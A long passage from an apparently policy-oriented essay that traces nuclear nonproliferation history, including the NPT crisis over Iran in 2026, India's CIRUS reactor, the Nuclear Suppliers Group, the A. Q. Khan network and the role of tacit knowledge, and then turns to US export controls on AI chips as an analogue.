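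On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two sides signed a preliminary deal in June, and Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported that Iran had pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. They soon disagreed about when inspections would start. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had signalled that inspectors would go to the enrichment sites. Tehran replied that this would happen only after a final deal.

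In September the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports a vote of 23 to three, with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against. China and Russia can veto Council resolutions, so new sanctions are unlikely.

Between February and late November, inspectors visited only Iran's Bushehr power plant. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The uranium may be under rubble, so this does not show that Iran has diverted any. Iran, Russia and China want the attacks to end, and guarantees against new ones, before full inspections resume (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers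 demand inspections*, 2026).

Iran's leaders are also discussing withdrawal more openly. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026) reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty, and that support for leaving had until then come mainly from parliament. Eleven days later a senior lawmaker said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal bill if the state decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

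Iran's case is evidence both for and against the treaty's value. Inspectors tracked its known stock of enriched uranium closely for years, and it had no bomb after 55 years of membership. But Israel and the United States bombed plants that were under safeguards, and nobody has bombed North Korea since it left the treaty. A government that compares the two might conclude that membership exposed Iran without protecting it.

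### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference, in New York, ended on 22 May without a final document. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) points out that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. Russia blocked the 2022 document over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

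This time the main obstacle was the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the Americans insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision. He had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

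Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear states, despite their quarrels, also helped weaken the text by working together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists a moratorium on producing fissile material and a successor to New START, the expired American-Russian arms treaty, among the points in the first draft that were later dropped.

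A failed conference does not change anyone's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed afterwards. Conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty survived. The greater danger is that non-nuclear states will lose interest in the treaty because the nuclear states keep putting off disarmament, their side of the bargain.

Nobody in New York argued that a non-nuclear member may build a bomb. Iran objected to being named, and its official position is still that it does not want a bomb. The treaty depended on that agreement about what was forbidden and on inspectors who could measure it. Both were possible because a bomb needs kilograms of material that people can weigh, seal and trace. Iran still formally accepts the ban, but inspectors have been unable to weigh the uranium there since June 2025.

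## India's 1974 test and the controls on nuclear exports

India refused to join the NPT, so the treaty did not bind it. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had given it as development aid. Less than a year later, the main exporters of nuclear equipment met secretly in London to discuss what they should stop selling.

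### A reactor for peaceful purposes

In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The National Security Archive lists the programme, along with the French and Chinese weapons programmes, among the 1950s developments that made proliferation more likely.

Canada made India a similar offer. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement the two countries reached that April, Canada paid to design and manufacture the reactor and trained Indian staff to run it. India provided the site, labour and local materials, and the reactor was to be used only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water. CIRUS started up in 1960. The agreement gave Canada no means of checking what India did with the reactor's plutonium.

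Canada tried to add some checks when it supplied fuel for the reactor. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat, describing them in confidence to an American official. India's atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although Canada admitted in its letter setting out the terms that nobody could distinguish it from plutonium from Indian fuel. The American replied that this meant Canada had no safeguards.

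Williamson privately agreed. He said the head of Canada's state nuclear company had negotiated the original deal with Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, before the Canadian foreign ministry knew. By 1960 the Canadians feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone with its own fuel, and that a breakdown would embarrass Canada. The American worried that other buyers would hear of the terms and that American manufacturers would press Washington to match them.

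In 1964 India opened a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, that could separate the plutonium from the used fuel. That May, State Department analysts concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose to, although they had no evidence that it had. The Hindu reports that they cited how often India changed the reactor's fuel. Frequent changes yield plutonium better suited to bombs, as Swedish planners had known at Ågesta.

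The remaining safeguard was the word "peaceful", and the governments disagreed about what it meant. Engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union were studying nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing gas, and India claimed the right to do the same. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from an American diplomat on the day of the test, noted that Washington had warned India in 1970 that it would not consider any explosion using CIRUS plutonium peaceful. India had never agreed to that interpretation. Schneider also reviewed Indian officials' public statements about their studies of nuclear explosives and found no deception.

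India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India now admits it was testing a weapon design. Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with India, but India still had the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2005), CIRUS was India's main source of weapons plutonium until a larger Indian-built reactor took over in the 1980s.

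### Why the suppliers changed their minds

India's 1974 test surprised the US government. According to Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, American intelligence agencies had felt "no sense of urgency" about whether India was preparing a test, and they had reported less on the subject in the 20 months before it.

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that a month after the test, Kissinger told the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy" too. Sharp asked what he should tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear technology, and Kissinger seems to have had no answer.

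India had obtained its reactor openly, and other countries were trying to buy more useful equipment. The United States was negotiating reactor sales to Israel, Egypt and Iran. France was selling plants that could separate plutonium, and West Germany was preparing a large deal with Brazil. Each exporter had reason to fear losing orders to a competitor if it insisted on strict terms. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger in 1975 of "crass business interests" that considered proliferation insoluble and therefore wanted to keep selling.

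The idea of coordinating exports predated India's test. The National Security Council's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), dated eight weeks earlier, proposed talks among suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The test brought the proposal the senior attention that the subject had lost under Nixon. Kissinger's advisers argued that the spread of the bomb would raise the danger of nuclear war and make other countries more independent of the United States.

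### From the trigger list to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

A group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, was already at work under the Swiss academic Claude Zangger. It drew up a "trigger list" of exports that needed safeguards under the NPT, so called because selling one triggers the requirement for inspections. The list covered equipment and materials but not the technology for making them. France was not on the committee because it had not joined the treaty, so it could sell without safeguards and undercut the other exporters.

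In August 1974 Kissinger approved talks with Moscow and Paris. He did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and he chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced exporters over a large public conference. The Soviet Union, Britain and Canada agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if France did, and the Americans expected the same of Japan.

France worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a cartel. Kissinger won France over by promising that decisions would require consensus, meetings would be confidential and new rules would not apply to contracts already signed. The Americans therefore had to fight the French sales to South Korea and Pakistan separately.

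The governments of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan met in London in April 1975. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which would require a buyer to accept inspectors at all its nuclear plants. France would accept safeguards only on what a supplier had sold and any material the exported plants produced. The United States favoured the Canadian position but gave way to keep France in the group.

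By November they had agreed on guidelines. Suppliers would export items on a new trigger list only under IAEA safeguards and after the buyer had promised not to make nuclear explosives. The list included the know-how for running a centrifuge plant. Suppliers would also use "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and consult one another about sensitive cases. Each government carried out these common policies itself, and they did not have the force of a treaty. George Vest, the American negotiator, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

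These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven more states joined in 1976, but the group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members still disagreed about full-scope safeguards. Its list left out dual-use goods, ordinary industrial products that a weapons programme can use. In 1978 and 1979 the British discovered that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, which control the power supply to centrifuges. The United States pressed the other suppliers one by one to block such sales.

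The group met again only after the 1991 Gulf War had exposed Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq had bought much of the programme's equipment abroad as ordinary industrial goods. In 1992 the members adopted a dual-use list covering items such as special steels and precision machine tools. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of selling reactors and fuel, 17 years after Canada had proposed this condition.

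That rule excluded India, which kept its military plants closed to inspectors. In September 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner and customer. India promised to open its civilian plants to inspection and maintain its moratorium on testing, but it kept its weapons and stayed out of the NPT. Supporters argued that more of India's reactors would be under safeguards and that India had not passed on its nuclear technology. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons, and that the exemption rewarded the country whose test had led to the group's creation. The National Security Archive says the exemption "haunts the nonproliferation regime". The exemption also showed that requiring consensus did not protect the group's standard when its strongest member wanted an exception.

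### Why fissile material is a good control point

Exporters concentrated on fissile material because it is the part of a bomb that outsiders can most easily control. Assembling the weapon is much harder to observe. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that it can be done in small or scattered laboratories, whereas enrichment and reprocessing need large, observable plants or give off detectable emissions. Inspectors who monitor production can therefore limit a programme and get early warning of it.

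For the first two decades, only a few states could build such plants. The enrichment plant the Americans built during the Second World War used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Few companies could supply the specialised parts, so a handful of governments could restrict the trade. Inspectors can also keep accounts of the material.

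Suppliers can also meet civilian demand without handing over the means to produce weapons material. A country that wants electricity can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant. Cheap American uranium undermined Sweden's plan in this way. Selling fuel also made it easier to defend withholding the rest of the technology, since buyers did not need it for power. Canada did hand over the means to produce weapons material when it supplied CIRUS, because a research reactor that runs on natural uranium is itself a good way to produce plutonium.

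Selling fuel is not a perfect separation either. Enriching uranium takes the most work at the start, when the uranium-235 is very dilute. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 4 per cent, a normal level for a power reactor, has already received about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. A state with imported fuel and a small enrichment plant could therefore reach 90 per cent much faster than one starting from natural uranium. But the fuel is under safeguards, so diverting it would probably alert inspectors.

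### What nuclear assistance did

If foreign help spreads nuclear weapons, export controls should limit that spread. A 2009 statistical study by Matthew Kroenig found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive help, meaning weapon designs, weapons-grade material or plants to produce it. Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that even peaceful help made a country more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if it faced a military threat.

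India fits Fuhrmann's finding better than Kroenig's, since Kroenig does not count a research reactor for peaceful use as a sensitive transfer. But India also shows how the statistics could overstate the effect of nuclear help. The weak inspection terms that India got from Canada in 1960, before the reactor was running, may mean that Bhabha already wanted to keep a weapons option open. If governments that are already interested in a bomb seek out nuclear help, they will acquire weapons more often than others even if the help makes little difference.

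Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* disputes the link between civilian nuclear power and proliferation. Miller accepts that a civilian programme gives a state more technical ability, but argues that it also makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. The United States, for example, could threaten the loan for South Korea's second reactor. Miller's argument supports the suppliers' compromise of selling power reactors while withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it weakens the case for denying civilian technology altogether.

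Even sensitive nuclear help often failed to produce a bomb. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kroenig's count of at least 14 such transfers between 1958 and 2002 and says their success was limited. Buyers got machines and drawings but not their designers' practical experience, and the states that asked for help were often those least able to use it. Export controls would therefore have prevented some transfers that would not have produced a bomb anyway.

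### Kemp's case against relying on controls

The gas centrifuge weakened the main reasons for controlling production. It spins a tube of uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through many of them in turn. In the passage Milan quotes, Kemp estimates that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a plant producing enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

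*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports, and that inspectors would find a secret plant very hard to detect. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, but that running a research programme well remained difficult. He thought this difficulty had held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

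Some of the knowledge had never been secret for long. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt his machine at the University of Virginia and described it in an unclassified report in 1960. The British programme built on that report, and the head of Iraq's programme says he got a copy from an Italian. Australia's project began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. According to the National Security Archive, a 1960s study by Union Carbide for the US Atomic Energy Commission found that a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant for weapons, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

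Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that countries developing simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Pakistan took six with a more complicated European design that Khan had stolen. The two years cover only the development of a working machine, not building thousands of them, running the plant or making a weapon. Still, the estimate suggests that an export ban would not delay a competent state much at this stage if it chose a simple design.

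The history of actual bombs supports Kemp less. Pakistan is the only state that made its first nuclear weapon with uranium from centrifuges, and it relied heavily on foreign designs and parts. If most states have been able to make a simple centrifuge since the 1980s, it is striking that none has used one of its own to get a first bomb. Kemp's explanation is that most governments are satisfied with being able to build a weapon and value their trade and alliances more than having one. Sweden, one of his examples, supports this. But we would also expect no such bomb if the route were harder than the technical studies suggest, and there are too few attempts to tell which explanation is right.

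Kemp wants governments to do more to reduce the threats that make states want the bomb and to strengthen the norm against it. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear experts have disagreed since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or influence demand.

### What a delay is worth

CISSM's *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, finds that denial has "slowed but rarely stopped" determined buyers of dual-use technology. Whether slowing them is worth much depends on what else might end the programme in the meantime. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that a weapons programme ends because its government changes, an ally applies pressure or the two sides make a deal. A programme that needs *T* years then reaches a bomb with probability

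(1 − *h*)^*T*

If *h* is 10 per cent, a two-year programme succeeds 81 per cent of the time and a six-year programme 53 per cent. The four-year delay prevents more than a quarter of the bombs, even though the controls never stop a programme directly. If *h* is zero, every programme eventually succeeds and the controls only delay it.

South Korea had a high *h*. It stayed interested in the bomb after losing the French plant in January 1976, but its programme was still far from a weapon when Chun Doo-hwan scrapped it in 1981. India's *h* was lower. It had no ally able to order it to stop, its leaders faced a nuclear-armed China, and it had its reactor and reprocessing plant before the controls came.

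Controls also force a buyer to use front companies and smugglers, whom intelligence agencies can watch. Kemp's simple centrifuge would remove this warning, since a state that makes its own parts has less to import. Export controls therefore worked only while bomb makers needed something from abroad that a few governments agreed to withhold, and only if someone used the time gained to change the buyer's mind.

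## Pakistan and Libya: what copied designs could buy

In December 1975 the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took home to Pakistan copied drawings of uranium centrifuges that a European consortium had developed. Export controls mostly restrict equipment and material, and drawings are harder to stop at a border. Pakistan used the drawings to make its first bomb material. Khan and his partners later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and apparently North Korea, and Libya also got drawings for a bomb. This is the nuclear case closest to the theft of an AI model's weights, because much of what Khan took and sold was information.

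### How Khan got the drawings

Khan moved to Europe in 1961 to study engineering. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam firm that did research for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges through Urenco to make reactor fuel. Albright recounts in *Peddling Peril* that FDO got around Urenco's rules to hire Khan. Foreigners needed approval from a committee of the three governments to see classified centrifuge work. FDO avoided the committee by estimating that Khan would see only less sensitive papers, and his supporters at the firm added that he wanted to settle in the Netherlands. Dutch officials cleared him only for low-level Dutch information.

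Hardly anyone enforced the limit on Khan's access. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work, according to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate German centrifuge designs, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them.

By Khan's own account, India's nuclear test in May 1974 moved him to act. That September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. Bhutto already wanted a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Milestones, 1955-2009* dates his order to build one to 1972. Pakistan's atomic energy commission had been trying without success to buy a plutonium plant from France, and Khan offered a second route through enriched uranium.

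Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited Khan earlier than he admitted. A colleague who visited Urenco's suppliers in 1974 found that Khan had already been making enquiries there, which gives the suspicion some support. A secret Dutch inquiry in 1979 concluded that Pakistan was unlikely to have planted him from the start.

By the autumn of 1975 Dutch officials believed Khan was a spy. The economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, had the security service follow him but decided not to arrest him straight away. Lubbers later said that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment, to be honest". He was worried that Urenco's secrets would reach its American and Japanese competitors. Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December with the blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that made centrifuge parts and materials. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence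 in 1983. He won his appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

### Seven years to weapons-grade uranium

Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976. In April 1978, 28 months after Khan left Amsterdam, it enriched uranium for the first time. The most exact dates for what followed come from Khan, who liked to talk up his achievements. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) summarises a television interview in which Khan said that Pakistan had reached 90 per cent enrichment by early 1983, and that he told General Zia, Pakistan's ruler, in December 1984 that a weapon was ready to test. Laufer puts Pakistan's first bomb's worth of enriched uranium in the mid-1980s, which roughly agrees with Khan's account.

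Pakistan took about seven years after the theft to make weapons-grade uranium and nine to have a weapon, if Khan is right. The United States had done both for the first time in less than four years, though with far more money and many of the world's best physicists.

Montgomery blames part of the delay on the stolen plans. Urenco had given up on the design before Khan stole it, and his copies were incomplete and inaccurate. They also left out the reasons for the design choices, which an engineer needs to know before changing anything. Pakistan dropped its work on a simpler machine of its own in favor of Khan's, and then had to revise all its other enrichment plans. Montgomery argues that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation, based on Kemp's finding that simple home-made centrifuges took less time on average.

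For Pakistan that seems too strong. An average development time includes only countries that finished, and Pakistan might not have finished without foreign suppliers. Khan wrote that making the parts at home would have "cost an enormous amount of time" and that the project would then have died early. He had an interest in looking indispensable, but Albright agrees that Pakistani industry could not have done the work. If so, the list of companies was probably worth more to Pakistan than the drawings, because it let the country buy what it could not make while export controls still missed many of the goods involved.

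China also seems to have given Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. This comes from news reports that Dennis treats with some caution in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He thinks the gift hardly sped Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. The effect could have been larger, since Khan claims a finished weapon only two years later. The rest of the atomic energy commission, which competed with Khan's laboratory, was developing the weapon itself. Pakistan first tested in May 1998, about two weeks after India's second round of tests.

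### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was moving to a faster centrifuge, which left him with a surplus of older ones. Western intelligence agencies were watching him as a buyer for Pakistan's own programme and apparently missed the change in his orders.

Iran was probably the first customer, receiving its first centrifuge parts around 1989. Laufer reports that Khan had shipped Iran more than 2,000 components by 1995, though Pakistan's government says the transfers ended in 1991. Iran's engineers recognised that the machine was poor, but did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

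In 1990 Khan may also have offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment. Inspectors found an Iraqi memo about the offer five years later but could not establish whether it was authentic. The Iraqis seem to have turned him down because they suspected a trap.

The North Korean deal is the least clear. Khan's laboratory worked with North Korea on missiles in the 1990s, and he visited at least 13 times. Investigators suspect Pakistan traded centrifuges for missile technology. North Korea chose the better of the two Pakistani machines and learned to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not make that test happen sooner.

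Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had started the transfers himself. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him and put him under house arrest. Khan also claimed that Pakistan's army chief in the 1990s knew of the North Korean exchange, which the general denies.

### What Libya got for its money

Libya began trying to build a centrifuge in the early 1980s with the help of a foreign expert. Khan first offered to sell it the technology in January 1984. The Libyan official who heard the offer thought the work too demanding for his country, and Libya declined. The foreign expert left in 1992 without having produced a working centrifuge. The IAEA's final report on the Libyan programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), describes the later deals.

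| Period | What Libya received | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–91 | Information on the older centrifuge | No complete machines; Libya thought the information was not worth the price |
| 1997 | 20 assembled older centrifuges and parts for 200 more | One machine ran successfully by October 2000; Libya began three linked groups and completed none |
| 2000–01 | About two tonnes of uranium gas | Libya says it never put any in a centrifuge |
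| 2000–03 | Two newer centrifuges and many parts from an order for 10,000 | The rotating parts never came |
| 2001–02 | Documents on designing and making a bomb | No sign of any work on them |

Khan reportedly received more than $100 million from these sales. Libya never enriched any uranium. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, saw equipment still in unopened crates when he visited in December 2003. Hart and Kile report in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libya said it had not tried to judge whether the bomb documents were any good, because it had nobody competent to read them.

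Pakistan and Libya both began with versions of the same older centrifuge. Pakistan went from drawings to enriched uranium in 28 months, while Libya, which received assembled machines, needed about three years to get one through a test. Pakistan had engineers, an atomic energy commission and Khan, who had spent three years working among Urenco's specialists. Libya had very little relevant industry, and Hart and Kile conclude that its "short cuts" did not bring it appreciably closer to a weapon.

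Motive may explain some of the difference. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971, and its leaders wanted the bomb badly. Montgomery notes that Colonel Muammar Qadhafi may have wanted his programme largely so that he could bargain it away.

Libya also stopped before its largest purchase was tested. Inspectors could not find out who was supposed to make the missing rotating parts, and an unidentified supplier may have been working on them. Dennis doubts that Libya could have run such a plant even with every part, since no Libyan had the skills and Khan was unlikely to move Pakistan's experts there. He is probably right, but the record is not enough to confirm it.

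In March 2003, days before the American-led invasion of Iraq, Libya's intelligence chief approached his British counterparts and offered to give up the programme. American and British agencies had known since 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they had infiltrated his network. In October they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted on its way to Libya. Libya announced on 19 December that it was renouncing nuclear weapons.

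Officials in the Bush administration credited the war and the intercepted ship. Other observers pointed out that Libya had been signalling for years that it wanted to escape its isolation, and Libya's prime minister said that the weapons were using up scarce resources for little benefit. All of these probably contributed to the agreement. The programme had produced nothing, which certainly made it easier for Qadhafi to give up. Within a year, he complained that Libya had not received enough in return.

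### Three physicists at Livermore

Khan's customers were paying for secrets. The American government had already tested how much the secrets of bomb design mattered. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. The aim of this Nth Country Experiment, according to documents quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was a credible weapon that would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations."

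David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could use Livermore's computers and unclassified technical help but had to avoid anything secret. The committee overseeing them accepted questions only in writing, because the laboratory feared that a reaction in conversation might reveal that they were on the right track.

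The laboratory had allowed one year, but the physicists finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967, experts evaluated the design on paper in a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials around the country. They learned the result only after their last briefing, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the report, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The National Security Archive published newly declassified records of the project in 2025, with most of the technical content still blacked out.

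Keeping a bomb design secret therefore gave a government little protection, even before Khan. Two or three able people could work one out from published physics, and unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists at the start, they already knew that a bomb was possible.

The experiment does not show that any small country could have done the same. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not. He put the experiment's physicists in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they had the support of one of the world's best-equipped laboratories. The exercise also assumed that the small country already had its plutonium. An appendix estimated that the plants to produce it would cost about $60 million, employ several hundred people and cost $10 million a year to run, and it described plutonium as the weapon's major expense.

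Nobody built the bomb, so the judges could say that the design looked sound, but not whether its designers could have turned it into a working weapon. Selden went on to a career in weapons work. After 2001 he worried that terrorists might build a bomb, though he thought they would need to be "really technically savvy" and have a lot of resources.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Frank told his audiences that after the war many people had believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of Edinburgh University made this a general argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire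 by practice and cannot fully put into words. In a newspaper version, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

The Manhattan Project's physicists expected designing the bomb to be easy once they had the fissile material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the job would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

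In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. They also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so one cannot tell from the four years how much of the delay came from missing skills.

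Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though British scientists had brought home skills from Los Alamos. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, those skills should have given Britain a substantial head start. Its slow progress suggests that money and industry mattered at least as much.

Livermore itself is a cleaner example. Dennis describes how its designers, soon after the laboratory opened in 1952, had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge and plenty of material. Their first two tests failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. The failures were partly due to the designs being new, but the designers were trained professionals who presumably thought their bombs would work. The Nth Country Experiment ended before any test, at a stage when the Livermore designs had also looked fine.

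MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if the last experienced designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented, and a government that wanted them back would have to relearn much of the craft. Dennis puts the number of fully experienced American designers at about 50 even at the height of the Cold War, and each took roughly ten years to train.

They accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did, and they do not claim that a lack of tacit knowledge makes anyone safe. Dennis calls that lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A determined state with enough time and money will eventually acquire the skills, as North Korea did.

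Iran did so too, at least for enrichment. It learned to improve on the poor machine it had bought and eventually enriched uranium close to weapons grade. Ten years after the first shipments, its programme might have looked like a failed copy, as Libya's did. Iran and Libya differed in how much industry they had to build on and how long they kept going.

Copying has also become easier. The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easy to pass on. Skills can spread too, once manufacturers build them into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories with an unusually gifted technician and now runs on a machine any laboratory can buy.

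Stolen designs added few nuclear states because each buyer still needed a factory, people who could run it, and years in which nobody stopped them. That limit would weaken if a government could buy the factory as easily as the designs. Khan attempted this in his last big sale to Libya, which was for a complete enrichment plant made abroad in pieces for Libyans to assemble.

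## Export controls on AI chips

Khan's customers could buy drawings more easily than a working factory. The AI equivalent of that factory is a data centre full of specialised chips, and the United States has restricted who may buy these chips since October 2022. The chips are the part of AI most often compared to fissile material, and only a few companies can make them.

In a 2024 paper that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues argue for controlling AI chips because governments can regulate hardware, which is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain, in a way they cannot regulate data or algorithms. They also accept that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and developers may undermine hardware controls by releasing trained models.

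### The first controls, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), BIS wanted to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The controls did not cover older types of chip. BIS also claims jurisdiction over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so the controls extended beyond American factories.

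The nuclear exporters agreed on common terms in London before applying them, whereas the United States imposed its chip controls alone in 2022. Lawyers noted that the long-term effect would depend on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar rules. Japan and the Netherlands did restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and in October 2023 BIS widened its own equipment controls, apparently to match theirs (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

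Until then, BIS had judged chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, so a manufacturer could slow that connection and keep selling. BIS replaced this test with performance density, roughly computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries. In December 2024, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added to the controls high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and more chipmaking equipment.

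### The AI Diffusion Framework

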